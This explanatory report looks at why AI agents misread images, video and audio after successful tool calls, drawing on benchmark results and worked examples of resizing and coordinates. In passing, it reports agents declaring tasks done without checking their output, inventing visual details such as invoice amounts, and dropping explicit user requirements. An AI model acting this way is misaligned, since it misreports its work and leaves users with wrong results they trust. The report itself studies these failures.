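# Why AI Agents Misread Images, Video and Audio After Their Tools Work

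## When the tool call works and the agent still misreads the evidence

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and acting again until it reports that the task is done. Most of its actions are tool calls, which are requests to run an outside function such as a web search, a speech recogniser or a program that extracts stills from a video. The model only writes the request, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments. The software around the model, called the harness, offers the tools, runs them and returns the results.

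People increasingly give agents work that mixes text with pictures, sound and video, such as drawing up a budget from a sketched floor plan, investigating a complaint from a phone recording or writing the minutes of a meeting. An agent can fail at this work by misusing its tools, for instance by passing the path of a file that does not exist. It can also fail when every tool works, by misreading a digit, looking at the wrong second of a video or attaching a sentence to the wrong picture. These mistakes produce no error in the log, so they are easy to miss.

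### How the loop runs

*Omni-Workspace* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly ordinary harness for its benchmark of 380 research-style tasks, and it illustrates how the loop works in practice. The agent starts with the user's request and the path of a folder, but none of the contents of the files in it. It has about two dozen tools for tasks such as listing files, opening an image or a video, cutting a clip, transcribing speech, running Python code, searching the web and writing a text file. In each round, the model writes one or more tool calls, and the harness executes them and appends the results to the conversation. If a tool has opened a media file, the media itself goes into the model's next input. The run ends when the model calls a tool named "finish", or after 50 steps. The full record of a run, with its reasoning, calls, results and output, is called the trajectory. Most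 of what researchers know about agent failures comes from people or other models reading trajectories.

A harness could give the model every file at the start instead of having the agent fetch them through tools. Wang and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which scored 55.62 out of 100 with working access to the folder and 33.43 when it received all the files in the first request and could not open them again. Part of the gap arises because some tasks require the agent to process a media file with code, which the second set-up does not allow. But the gap was still 19.89 points on the 211 tasks that need no such processing. Being able to reopen a file, or cut out the part that matters, seems to help a good deal even when the model has received every file at the start.

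### What a successful call guarantees

Tools and harnesses come from different developers, so they need a common format for requests and replies. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is one such format, and its specification covers tool calls in *Tools* (2026). A server, the program that provides the tools, lists each tool with a name, a description and a schema that formally defines the inputs it accepts. To use a tool, the harness sends its name and arguments. The server replies with the content of the result and a true-or-false flag, isError.

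The content may be text, an image, audio, a link to a file or an embedded file. There is no video type, so a video must be sent as a link, an embedded file, or still images and audio that another tool has extracted from it.

A failed tool call returns one of two kinds of error. An unknown tool name, a malformed request or a server fault produces a protocol error, which a model can rarely fix. A date in the wrong format, a value out of range or a failure in an outside service produces a tool execution error. This is an ordinary result with its error flag set to true and a message describing the problem, so that the model can correct its arguments and try again.

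An error flag set to false therefore guarantees little. For example, a tool that exports video frames can return the frame at second 12 of any video that long without reporting an error, even if the frame doesn't show what the user asked for. An optional output schema lets the harness check a little more, such as whether a temperature field holds a number. Nothing in the exchange checks how the model then interprets that number, because the server never receives the interpretation.

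The current revision of the protocol, from July 2026, removed the sessions that the November 2025 revision still had, according to the list of changes in Model Context Protocol (2026). A server that needs to connect one call with the next now issues an identifier, which the model has to include correctly in its later calls.

### One recording, five stages

Wang and colleagues mention meeting minutes as a typical job, in which the agent has to find the key discussions in a recording and connect them with slides and chat messages. Suppose a speaker in one recording points at a slide and proposes to cut "this figure" by a third, and the minutes must state the figure. Turning the recording into minutes takes five stages.

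The agent first passes a tool the path of the recording and gets back the video, a clip, a transcript or a batch of stills. Some tools return less than their names suggest. In Omni-Workspace, the clipping tools return only the path of the new clip, and the agent is instructed to open the clip before relying on its contents. An agent that skips this step hasn't seen the clip, even though its tool call succeeded.

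The data must then reach the model in a form it can process, which is the encoding stage. Mokaria, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks*, distinguish three routes:

- In delegated perception, a tool turns the media into words and the model reads the words.
- In late fusion, a separate encoder for each medium turns the picture or sound into embeddings, which are lists of numbers of the same kind that the language model uses for words.
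- In early fusion, perception is part of the model itself, which takes in the raw media and can relate them to one another as it works.

Delegated perception is a case of media conversion because the model receives transcripts, descriptions or measurements instead of the recording. Mokaria and colleagues see a significant loss of information wherever a system converts other media into language. In the example, the transcript includes the words "this figure" but doesn't record the pointing hand. Late and early fusion are both native perception because the model receives the image, audio or video as input. This avoids the loss from conversion, but the model may still receive fewer or coarser frames than the file contains.

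Next, the model has to read the number off the slide. This takes fine-grained visual extraction (reading small or dense details such as a digit, a table cell or an exact count). It also has to find when the speaker makes the proposal, which takes temporal localisation (finding when an event starts and ends in a recording).

The fourth stage is matching, which researchers call cross-modal alignment. The agent must establish that pieces of evidence in different media refer to the same moment, object or fact. If the slide holds four numbers, the agent must connect the sentence with the slide that was on screen when the speaker said it, and then with the number the speaker was pointing to. An agent can transcribe the sentence and read all four numbers correctly, but still put the wrong number in the minutes.

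Finally the agent writes the result and checks it, ideally by opening the finished file and comparing it with the recording.

Execution success means that the right tool ran with valid arguments and returned a usable result, even if the agent then misinterpreted it. The term applies to the first stage and to the final call that writes the file. A perception failure occurs during extraction or matching, when the needed evidence was within the agent's reach but the agent did not extract, locate or match it correctly.

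Encoding errors are harder to classify. If the harness provides only a transcript, the agent cannot see the pointing hand, and the fault lies with whoever designed the system. If the agent could have opened the video but settled for the transcript, the evidence was available, so the definition above makes this a perception failure. It could equally be called a bad choice of tool, and benchmarks differ in how they count such cases.

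### TOBench

Pi3AI's *TOBench*, released in May 2026 and called MM-ToolBench in some places, is the benchmark that most directly contrasts tool errors with perception errors. It has 100 tasks, 27 MCP servers and 324 tools. Most of the servers are existing community projects for uses such as Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, web browsing, maps and speech recognition. The tasks fall into two families, Customer Service and Intelligent Creation, and twenty subcategories. A semi-automatic pipeline generated scenarios, tasks and scoring programs, which people then audited.

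Each task gives the agent a folder of files, a professional role and rules for that role. A second language model plays the user and is given the user's wishes but not the rules. In one task, a hotel manager asks for a welcome slide for a boy's tenth birthday. The manager does not mention font sizes, but the agent's rules require a 32-point title and a 24-point greeting. They also require the agent to check the finished layout and adjust it.

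That last requirement is typical. The developers wanted to test a loop in which the agent takes in the material, does the work, inspects the result and revises it if necessary. They built tools that render slides, spreadsheets and Word documents as images, so that an agent can see its output as the user will see it.

Each task has its own scoring criteria, which are of three kinds. Code checks fixed requirements such as file names, worksheet names and required fields. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, judges layout and visual content. For facts that depend on tools or the live web, the scoring program reads the tool log and, if necessary, queries the source again. A task passes only if it meets every criterion, so one miscounted item fails an otherwise perfect budget.

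The standard commands in the code repository for Pi3AI's *TOBench* allow 100 tool-call steps per task. Gemini 3 Pro acts as both the simulated user and the judge, and users are asked not to change this. It is also one of the models under test, which is not ideal, though its score shows no obvious sign of favour.

The best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, completed 41.0% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32.0%, and humans completed 94.0%. The table lists selected results as percentages of tasks passed.

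| Model | Customer Service (easy / medium / hard) | Intelligent Creation (easy / medium / hard) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 65.5 / 28.6 / 0.0 | 70.0 / 50.0 / 15.4 | 41.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.8 / 21.4 / 20.0 | 70.0 / 40.0 / 0.0 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.3 / 25.0 / 10.0 | 60.0 / 40.0 / 0.0 | 32.0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.7 / 21.4 / 11.1 | 70.0 / 11.1 / 7.7 | 26.8 |
| GPT-4o | 7.1 / 3.6 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 10.0 / 0.0 | 6.1 |

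With 100 tasks, one percentage point is one task. If the tasks are treated as independent draws, a score of 41 has a 95% margin of roughly ten points either way, so the ranking of the leading models is uncertain. The gap to the human score is far too large to be explained by sampling error. The hard task groups are small (the percentages are consistent with ten tasks in Customer Service and thirteen in Intelligent Creation), and no model passed more than two tasks in either group.

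### Newer models on neighbouring tests

These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and Pi3AI's leaderboard lists nothing newer. Omni-Workspace, a benchmark from November 2026, gives some idea of what has changed since. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest of the 18 models tested, with 65.93, ahead of Qwen3.7-Plus with 64.78.

The difference between 65.93 on Omni-Workspace and 41.0 on TOBench doesn't measure progress, because the two benchmarks use different tasks and Omni-Workspace gives partial credit, with 90% of the score for content and 10% for format. Two models that took both tests scored much higher on Omni-Workspace. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 30.0% of tasks on TOBench and scored 59.89 on Omni-Workspace, while Qwen3.6-Plus passed 32.0% and scored 58.34. Comparing models within Omni-Workspace is more informative. The two leaders there scored between 4.9 and 7.6 points higher than these two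 models, which is a real but modest gain.

*Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), a report on a model for text, images, sound and video, includes scores for a still newer system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which led the four models compared on two tests. It scored 78.6 on RUC-NLPIR's *OmniGAIA*, a set of 360 tasks with video, image and audio inputs in which the agent searches the web, runs code and returns a verifiable answer. It scored 45.0 on AgenticVBench, a test of multimodal tool use that ran inside the coding agent Claude Code. So a strong model of autumn 2026 can look fairly competent or score below 50, depending on what the test requires. A benchmark that requires an answer is also more lenient than one that requires a finished file with no errors.

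### How TOBench sorts its failures

TOBench's developers sorted the failures into five top-level categories:

- Tool call error: the agent picks the wrong tool, leaves out a necessary one, plans its calls badly, or calls a tool that does not exist.
- Tool parameter error: the tool is right and the arguments are wrong, because a value has the wrong type, exceeds the length of the file, points to the wrong object, is missing, or is an invention.
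- Multimodal capability deficit: the agent has the media and fails to perceive it correctly or to combine it with other evidence.
- Self-verification failure: the agent declares success without looking at the result, or checks only that the file exists, or inspects the parts and never the whole.
- Non-agent error: the cause lies in a server, an outside service or a limit of the underlying model, or the log merely contains the word "error".

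The multimodal deficit has five subtypes:

- Fine-grained perception: the agent sees the image and misses a small detail or a piece of structure, such as an invoice field.
- Visual-spatial understanding: it misjudges coordinates, geometry or layout, and so crops the wrong area or lets elements overlap.
- Video temporal relationship understanding: it picks the wrong second for an event, or misses an action that falls between the frames it sampled.
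- Cross-modal information fusion: it fails to align text, images, sound, video or documents, for example a spoken description and the video timeline.
- Multimodal hallucination: it makes up visual content when it should admit uncertainty or call another tool.

Most of these categories fit the five stages well. Tool call and parameter errors belong to the first stage, the first three subtypes to extraction, fusion to matching, and self-verification to the last stage. Hallucination is harder to place, because the agent may not have tried to extract anything. TOBench has no category for encoding failures. It classifies the failure as a non-agent error when a large media file exceeds the model's input limit, and as a deficit in the agent's understanding of time when a sparse set of frames misses the decisive action.

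Parameter and perception errors are also less distinct than they appear in the list. An agent that misjudges where an object is in a picture will pass the wrong crop coordinates to a tool, and a labeller could record the error under parameters (wrong region) or under visual-spatial understanding (wrong crop). The two categories need different fixes, so the choice matters to anyone who wants to act on the counts.

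### The central finding

TOBench finds that tool call and tool parameter errors are the most common failures overall. Many runs fail before perception matters because the model has chosen the wrong tool, left out an operation or passed invalid arguments. Once the model has reached the right family of tools and basic execution succeeds, perception and cross-modal errors dominate. TOBench identifies problems with fine-grained extraction, spatial reasoning, temporal localisation and aligning evidence across media.

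TOBench shows that perception is the main reason for failure among the runs that get past the tools. It does not show that perception is the main reason agents fail overall, so citing only this second part of the finding is misleading. The runs that get past the tools may also differ from the rest in other ways. The pattern across models is consistent with this reading. Stronger models make fewer elementary mistakes with tool formats, and their remaining mistakes are mostly in multimodal reasoning and final checking. Weaker models make many mistakes of both kinds.

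The finding rests on a heatmap of error counts for each model and subcategory. TOBench gives no overall percentage for any category, so readers can't tell what share of failures is perceptual. It describes the sorting of failures as manual, but Pi3AI's repository contains an analysis script that by default sends failed trajectories to Gemini 3 Pro for labelling. It is unclear how the work was divided between people and the model. The evidence is probably good enough to support a claim about which of two broad groups is larger, but it is weak support for more detailed claims.

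Omni-Workspace, from later in the year, offers a partial check. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3.7-Max label the errors in 760 trajectories, one from each of two Gemini models on every task. Among errors in single operations, perception and search errors dominated, ahead of faulty tool calls. This differs from TOBench's overall results but resembles its results for stronger models, which makes sense because both Gemini models are fairly capable and had two dozen tools to master, compared with TOBench's 324. Again, a model labelled the errors, and a single run may contain several.

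The labeller found 414 perception errors and 272 cases in which the agent dropped or replaced an explicit user requirement. Wang and colleagues then changed the harness so that the agent wrote down what it saw in each media file and kept a running checklist of the requirements. Dropped or replaced requirements fell from 272 to 191, while perception errors fell only from 414 to 407.

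## How small visual details are lost

Notes like those the agents kept in Omni-Workspace can only record what the model has perceived, and some details in an image may be lost before the model starts to interpret it.

A vision-language model does not work on the image file directly. The image usually goes through four steps before it reaches the part of the model that handles language:

1. The system shrinks the image if its sides or its total area exceed a limit.
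2. It cuts the image into small square patches, often 28 or 32 pixels wide.
3. A neural network called the vision encoder turns each patch into an embedding. It also takes the other patches into account, so the numbers for one corner of a table can reflect the lines that run into it.
4. Many systems then merge neighbouring patches, which leaves the language model with fewer units to process. These units are the visual tokens, and they take up room in the model's input just as words do.

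Every token takes computation and costs money, so providers cap the number per image. Google's *Vision understanding* describes a scheme in which the developer picks a budget of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 visual tokens, and the system creates up to nine patches for each token. A budget of 280 therefore allows up to 2,520 patches. The system shrinks the image until it fits, so a smaller budget results in a smaller image.

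### What resizing does to a floor plan

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, an image uses one token per patch of 28 × 28 pixels. Claude 4.7 and later models take an image at full size if neither side exceeds 2,576 pixels and it uses no more than 4,784 tokens. For other Claude models, the limits are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. The system shrinks an image that exceeds either limit to the largest size that meets both, keeping its proportions.

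Any text in the image shrinks by the same factor:

new text height = old text height × permitted length / original length

The permitted length is the length of the longer side after resizing. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the exact resizing rule and code to compute it. Under that rule, a floor plan of 6,000 × 4,000 pixels shrinks to 2,352 × 1,568 pixels. Room labels that were 20 pixels high end up 20 × 2,352 / 6,000 = 7.84 pixels high.

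The plan reaches the token limit before the edge limit of 2,576 pixels, so the edge limit is the wrong number to use in the formula. At 2,352 × 1,568 pixels, the plan fills 84 × 56 = 4,704 patches. One more pixel in each direction would add a column and a row, bringing the total to 4,845, which is over the limit. Anthropic notes that the token limit decides the final size of nearly all photos and screenshots.

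A word eight pixels high may still be legible from its overall shape, but overall shape doesn't help identify a digit. If the opening that distinguishes a 3 from an 8 was two pixels wide on the original plan, it is less than one pixel wide after the image is shrunk and blends into the surrounding strokes.

OpenAI uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels and lets the developer choose a level of detail. For GPT-6 Astra, the "high" setting allows 2,500 patches. The default setting, "original", keeps practically any image at full size but rejects images that need more than 30,000 patches. The floor plan needs 188 × 125 = 23,500 patches, so it stays at full size. The table applies these rules to the plan.

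| Model and setting | Size of the plan after resizing (pixels) | Height of a 20-pixel label (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" | 6,000 × 4,000 | 20 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,352 × 1,568 | 7.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | about 1,920 × 1,280 | 6.4 |
| Other Claude models | 1,344 × 896 | 4.5 |

For Gemini 4 and Gemini 3, Google's *Media resolution* lists limits in tokens rather than pixels. An image gets 1,120 tokens by default, and developers can choose from four settings between 280 and 2,240. These limits aren't enough to work out a label's height in pixels.

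Resizing normally produces no error message. Claude's interface shrinks oversized images by default, though a developer can tell it to reject them instead. An A4 page scanned at only 130 dots per inch measures 1,075 × 1,520 pixels. For Claude models with the lower limits, this is within the edge limit of 1,568 pixels, but the image needs 2,145 tokens, which exceeds the token limit. These models therefore receive it at 924 × 1,307 pixels.

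When the interface rejects an image, resending it at a lower detail setting can do more harm than the error. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000 × 6,000 image sent to GPT-5.6. The interface rejects the image at the "original" setting, where it needs 35,344 patches, but accepts it at "high" after reducing it to 2,500. A harness that switches to "high" after every rejection will make the call succeed, but the model will receive about 93% fewer patches.

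Higher resolution does not always help. For PDFs, Google finds that quality typically stops improving at the medium setting, and that the high setting rarely improves text recognition in standard documents. Gemini also receives the PDF's embedded text along with the page images, so it may be able to read an ordinary invoice without using the images. Resizing is mainly a risk for large drawings, dense scans and screenshots with small print.

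### Four causes of the same wrong digit

Suppose the plan gives the width of a door as 830 millimetres and the agent writes 880. At least four things could have caused the error, and they all look the same in the log. Resizing the plan may have made the digit illegible. The digit may have stayed legible, but the encoder lost the difference between a 3 and an 8. The encoder may have preserved the difference, but the language model didn't use it. Or the model may have had no clear reading and filled in a common door width.

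Resizing is the easiest of these to check. If a person can't read the label after shrinking the plan to the computed size, the model almost certainly can't either. A developer can also send the same image and question several times at "high" and at "original" and compare the answers. If the errors disappear at "original", resizing probably caused them. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* recommends "original" for dense scans, handwriting and tiny labels, because small visual signals otherwise often get lost. This is a provider's practical advice, not a controlled experiment, but together with the arithmetic it makes a convincing case that resizing loses small details.

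Encoding loss is harder to establish because nobody can inspect an embedding by eye. One way to test for it is to give the model the same content in words. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) contains 1,391 IQ-test-style puzzles that use either abstract shapes or natural images. For a diagnostic subset of 209, it adds human-checked text descriptions of what each puzzle contains, without hinting at the rule that solves it. If a model fails on the picture but succeeds on the description, it can evidently reason well enough, so the visual structure must have been lost earlier. If it fails on both, it has a reasoning problem and may have other problems too.

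This comparison can distinguish perception errors from reasoning errors, but it can't show whether a perception error comes from the encoder or from how the language model uses the encoder's output. To find out, researchers need access to that output, the embeddings. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell a 3 from an 8 using only the embeddings. If the probe succeeds where the full model fails, the encoder preserved the difference. Outsiders can only do this with models whose weights are public, which excludes Claude, GPT and Gemini.

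There is better evidence that models fail to use visual information they have. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) studies agents that call specialist vision tools, such as one that estimates how far away each part of a scene is and returns a depth map, which is itself an image. The paper introduces Perception Programs, which rewrite the tool's output as a short structured text listing what the tool found and where in the image. It tests them on HardBLINK, where the model must judge the relative depth of three, four or five marked points.

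*Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* reports that GPT-5 Mini scored 52.42% on its own and 81.45% with the text summaries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 55.65% to 77.68%. Part of these gains must come from the depth information itself, which the models didn't have on their own. Visual Sketchpad, an earlier method that lets the model work with tool results in visual form, is a fairer comparison. GPT-5 Mini scored 63.71% with it, almost 18 points lower than with the text summaries. The two methods differ in other ways too, so not all of that gap is due to the format. But a depth map consists of large smooth regions that should survive resizing and encoding quite well, so the loss more likely happens in the language model. The smallest model tested, InternVL3.5-2B, gained less than three points from the text, so a model also needs some reasoning ability before a better format can help it.

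An agent may also fill in a detail it can't see with what it expects to be there. Pi3AI classes this as multimodal hallucination in TOBench's list of errors, with examples that include invented invoice amounts and product defects that the agent "found" in a blurry picture. The label depends on someone reading the trajectory and judging that the agent guessed, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment. A clean test would be to blank out the door's width. If the model still answers 880, the number can't have come from the picture. Another would be to change a familiar object so that the usual answer becomes wrong, for instance by drawing a clock face with thirteen hours.

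A model often fills in a detail after losing it in one of the other ways. Anthropic warns that Claude may hallucinate when an image is low quality, rotated or under 200 pixels. The model has to write something, and it produces a plausible number more easily than a statement that the label is illegible. Plausible numbers are also often right, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model read the label.

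The right remedy depends on which explanation is true. Cropping and zooming can restore detail that resizing removed, but they do little when the model has already encoded a digit and fails to use it.

### The wedding budget

One failed TOBench run shows how hard it can be to find the cause of a failure from a log. A couple's event planner sends a hotel's agent a rough sketch of the seating for a wedding. The planner has written CANCELED in pencil next to one small table at the edge of the drawing. The agent has to produce a spreadsheet with the number of tables and chairs, their prices and working formulas, leaving out the canceled table and its chairs. The hotel charges $25 for a round table, $30 for a rectangular one and $5 for a chair.

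The agent, running on Gemini 3 Pro, opened the sketch and entered two round tables, one rectangular table and 28 chairs, for a total of $220. It should have entered 27 chairs, for a total of $215. The chair count is the only mistake Pi3AI reports. A customer would have little chance of noticing it, since the formulas add up correctly.

Pi3AI classifies the run under fine-grained perception and doesn't explain which chair the agent got wrong. The request refers to the cancelled table's "chairs", in the plural, so an agent that ignored the pencil note would have counted at least two too many. The count was off by only one, so the agent seems to have excluded the table and then miscounted, unless two mistakes partly cancelled out. It may have assigned one of the cancelled chairs to a neighbouring table, or counted a chair twice. It may also have expected an even number, since people tend to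 draw tables with chairs in facing pairs. That last possibility is a guess, but it would be easy to test by redrawing the sketch with 26 chairs and then with 28.

### Why counting with an exclusion is hard

Anthropic and OpenAI list counting as a weakness of their models, and Anthropic adds that large numbers of small objects are especially difficult. Patches don't line up with objects, so one chair may span four patches, and two chairs drawn close together may share one. The model has to work out from the embeddings how many separate objects there are, and it can't go through them one at a time unless it writes out a list.

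Leaving some chairs out of a count adds steps, even if every line of the drawing is legible. The agent has to find the pencil note and decide which table it refers to. It then has to decide which chairs belong to that table, though sketches rarely mark the boundary between two groups. It also has to remember those decisions while it counts the rest. If it misjudges one chair, the total will be wrong.

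A model can be very good at recognising chairs and still miscount them fairly often. Suppose there are 30 chairs on the sheet, including the cancelled ones, and the agent treats each one correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that it gets all 30 right is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. To get all 30 right 97% of the time, it would need an accuracy of 99.9% per chair. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors aren't independent and two of them can cancel out.

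*VLMs have Tunnel Vision* tested the underlying skill of chaining together evidence from several, possibly distant, parts of an image. The models had to compare two images in one kind of task, use each thing they found to work out where to look next in another, and follow a continuous line in a third. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all failed these tests and barely beat chance on two of the variants, even though some of the models had done well on earlier tests of simple vision. The wedding plan requires much the same skill, because the agent has to go from the note to the table and then to its chairs. The models tested are from 2025, and newer ones may well have improved.

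### VisualToolBench

The wedding budget is a single run, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. The most useful source on that is VisualToolBench, a benchmark from *Beyond Seeing* (Guo, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) that tests whether models can work on an image as well as look at it. It has 1,204 open-ended tasks from science and engineering, medicine, finance, sport and everyday life, and about half of them take several turns. The images are often rotated, badly framed or cluttered, so the model has to crop or enhance them to find what it needs. In one task, the relevant content is spread over several regions of a picture, and the model has to crop each one.

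The models get six tools. The most important runs Python code on an image and returns the result to the model. The models may make up to 20 calls per task, although people usually need fewer than five. Experts wrote 7,777 grading criteria in all, according to *VisualToolBench (VTB)*, Scale Labs' leaderboard page for the benchmark. A response passes only if it meets every criterion the experts rated as critical. Another model, o4-mini, grades the responses and agrees with human graders about 88% of the time.

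GPT-5 in its thinking mode, the best model in 2025, passed 18.68% of the tasks. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, analysed the mistakes of three representative models and found that 71% to 82% were visual perception errors (Scale Labs gives the range as 70% to 82%). This category covers any failure to identify, interpret or extract the relevant information in an image. It is wide enough to include all four of the causes above, and Scale AI doesn't report how much each contributes.

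The result looks robust for these tasks, but it doesn't show that perception causes three-quarters of all agent failures. The developers kept a task only if at least two of three leading models had failed it in a trial, and they deliberately made the visual evidence hard to get at. Both choices probably raise the share of perception errors. The small toolset also leaves less room for tool errors than TOBench's 324 tools do.

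*AgentVista*, another agent benchmark, found a similar result with a different mix of tools that relies heavily on web search. It sorted the failures of four models, and visual misidentification was the most common type for each. It traces many of these errors to the model matching fine visual details to the wrong thing. So the finding doesn't depend on one company's choice of tasks, though AgentVista's tasks are also deliberately rich in visual detail.

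Scores on VisualToolBench have since risen considerably. The ICLR 2026 version of *Beyond Seeing* reports 27.39% for the best model, Gemini 3 Pro. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, GPT-5.4 has 29.17% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads with 44.77%, well over double the best result of 2025. The error analysis predates these models. They may have improved mainly at perception, which would make perception errors a smaller share of the remaining mistakes, but the pass rates alone can't show whether they did.

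### The Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark

The best evidence on the newest models comes from Google DeepMind's Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark (MKA), released on 10 November 2026. Doshi and Caine (2026), in *Introducing the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark*, present it as a test of how agents reason across visually complex tasks. It has 200 tasks from ten industries. The agent receives a folder of project files, such as architectural drawings, engineering schematics or clinical scans, and must produce a report, spreadsheet, slide deck or marked-up image.

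The tasks are much larger than those of VisualToolBench. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark*, citing Google's technical paper, that each would take an experienced professional three to eight hours. Each task comes with two to 45 input files, averaging 7.3. PDFs make up 43% of the files, and images and scans another 23%. The creators required that each task be impossible to complete without the visual material.

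The results come from the *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company ran the agents in its own harness, with tools for running code, searching the web and viewing images, and allowed up to 250 turns. Each task had about 70 weighted criteria, which experts wrote and divided into basic checks that a good model should pass and harder ones that separate the strong models. The headline score is the weighted share of the harder criteria that the agent meets.

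Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 57%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 54% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 53%. With the basic checks included, the same three models scored 73.26%, 71.89% and 70.98% in Google's report. Rijo notes that Google's researchers treat these three as statistically tied, so their order may not reflect a real difference. Google designed the test and has models in it, but a competitor's model came first, which makes a serious bias towards Google's models less likely.

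So the best agents still miss over two-fifths of what the harder criteria require, on work where the pictures are essential. It is unknown how much of that comes from misreading, because the score combines perception with many other skills. An agent can read a schematic perfectly and still lose points because it doesn't know the building code, miscalculates a load or leaves out a section of the report. About a quarter of the weight is for visual design, or how the finished document looks, and 176 of the 200 tasks require the agent to create or modify a file.

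Artificial Analysis found that tasks ending in a Word document or a text file were the hardest, with no model above 52% on either. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon led on image outputs, while Claude Fable 5.2 led or shared the lead on PDFs, Word documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Although the tasks behind each type of output differ in other ways, this change in ranking also suggests that scores depend on more than how well the models read the input.

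## How agents misjudge position and layout

To circle a cracked pipe, click a button or cut out a signature, an agent must give a tool the object's position as numbers. Estimating that position is a separate skill from recognising the object. A model can correctly identify the Save icon in a toolbar but misjudge its position by 20 pixels, and a click that far off may hit the icon next to it.

*GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) tests the two skills together, using 994 instructions for clicking on a screenshot. The instructions come in pairs that share a screenshot but differ in one spatial relation, such as "left of" or "right of", so each has a different correct control. On 185 items that human annotators had checked, Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 19 models and hit the right control 60 times (32.4%). It hit the other control in the pair only twice, and the remaining 123 answers hit neither.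 People chose the right control on 96.9% of the items, but they only had to pick one of two boxes.

Something in the set-up may have depressed the overall score, because Jahin and Parvez report near-zero accuracy on real screenshots for every model, far below what similar models achieve on other tests. The items on which Claude hit one of the controls may also have been the easier ones. But the same pattern appears on the computer-drawn screenshots, where Claude Haiku 4.5 hit the target 36.3% of the time and came within two target diagonals of its centre 76.3% of the time.

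### Pixels, normalised coordinates and boxes

Models usually give a position as two numbers counted from the top left corner of the image, with x running to the right and y running down. The numbers may be pixels, or they may be normalised, meaning they run from 0 to 1 or 0 to 1,000 whatever the image's size. A box takes four numbers, for its left, top, right and bottom edges.

Mixing up these formats can make an agent click in the wrong place even when it has located the target correctly. The centre of a 1,024 × 768 pixel screen is (512, 384) in pixels and (500, 500) on the 0-to-1,000 scale. A tool that reads (500, 500) as pixels will click 116 pixels too low.

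*PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) explicitly asked for pixel coordinates, but Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly answered on a scale of 0 to 1,000 and scored 3.1%. Converting its answers to pixels raised the score to 78.1%, and the same conversion raised Qwen3.8 Max from 2.8% to 55.4%. Most of Gemini's apparent location errors therefore came from not following the requested format, which a harness can correct with one multiplication per axis.

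### Coordinates after a crop or resize

Agents often cut out part of an image and enlarge it. The model then reports positions within the crop, and the agent or its harness has to convert them before using them on the original:

x = x0 + x′/s

Here x′ is the reported position, x0 is where the crop's left edge lies in the original, and s is the crop's enlargement factor. The same rule gives the vertical position, using the crop's top edge instead.

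Suppose an agent is working on a contract scanned at 2,480 × 3,508 pixels. It crops a strip whose top-left corner is at (1200, 2900), doubles its width and height, and finds the left end of a signature line at (310, 84) in the enlarged strip. On the original page, the line starts at x = 1200 + 310/2 = 1355 and y = 2900 + 84/2 = 2942.

If the agent uses the crop coordinates without converting them, the signature goes to (310, 84), near the top of the page. If it adds the offset but forgets to divide by two, the signature goes to (1510, 2984), 155 pixels too far right and 42 too low. Both points lie on the page, so the tool accepts them without an error. When the agent converts correctly, enlarging the crop improves precision, because a ten-pixel error in the crop becomes a five-pixel error on the page. If the agent takes another crop from the enlarged strip, it has to convert twice, starting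 with the latest crop.

Shrinking a whole image calls for the same formula, with an offset of zero and an s below 1. However, a provider may shrink the image without notifying the agent. Jahin and Parvez found that the interfaces of all three commercial providers they tested returned coordinates for the shrunken copy. They had to rescale roughly 1,500 of GPT-5's 1,581 answers on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test with high-resolution screenshots, because the unconverted points missed their targets. They solved this by shrinking each image to a known size before sending it and recording the factor. Crops need the same precaution, because if an agent doubles the size of a strip and the provider then halves it, the true value of s is 1.

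### The rental agreement

One TOBench task depends almost entirely on coordinates. A rental agency has an image of a lease and wants the landlord's and tenant's signatures placed on the two signature lines at the bottom. The agent must scale each signature to the length of its line without changing its proportions, and must not cover the labels or any important text.

Pi3AI reports that Qwen 3.5 Plus, the best model on the benchmark overall, kept adjusting the position and size of the landlord's and tenant's signatures from turn 5 to turn 40. In the finished image, the landlord's signature still overlapped its label. The tenant's signature was far from its line and covered part of the footer, and both signatures were too large.

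This agent kept trying, but many of its attempts failed. A view of the page can show that a signature is in the wrong place, but not how many pixels to move it. The model has to estimate that distance using the same skill that produced the bad position. If it misjudges where the line is in one view, it will probably make similar errors in later views at the same size.

The agent needed a measurement. Suppose the line runs from (1355, 2942) to (1955, 2942), a length of 600 pixels, and the signature image is 900 × 300 pixels with no blank margin. To fill 80% of the line, the signature must be 480 pixels wide, which makes it 160 pixels high if it keeps its proportions. Centring it leaves 60 pixels at each end, so its top left corner belongs at x = 1355 + 60 = 1415 and y = 2942 − 160 = 2782. With those numbers, the agent could have placed the signature in one attempt, then looked at the page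 to check for text above the line.

Pi3AI classifies the run under visual-spatial understanding but shows only the original lease and the result, so a conversion error is also possible. The agent may have located the lines correctly in a shrunken view and then passed those coordinates to a tool that worked on the full-size page.

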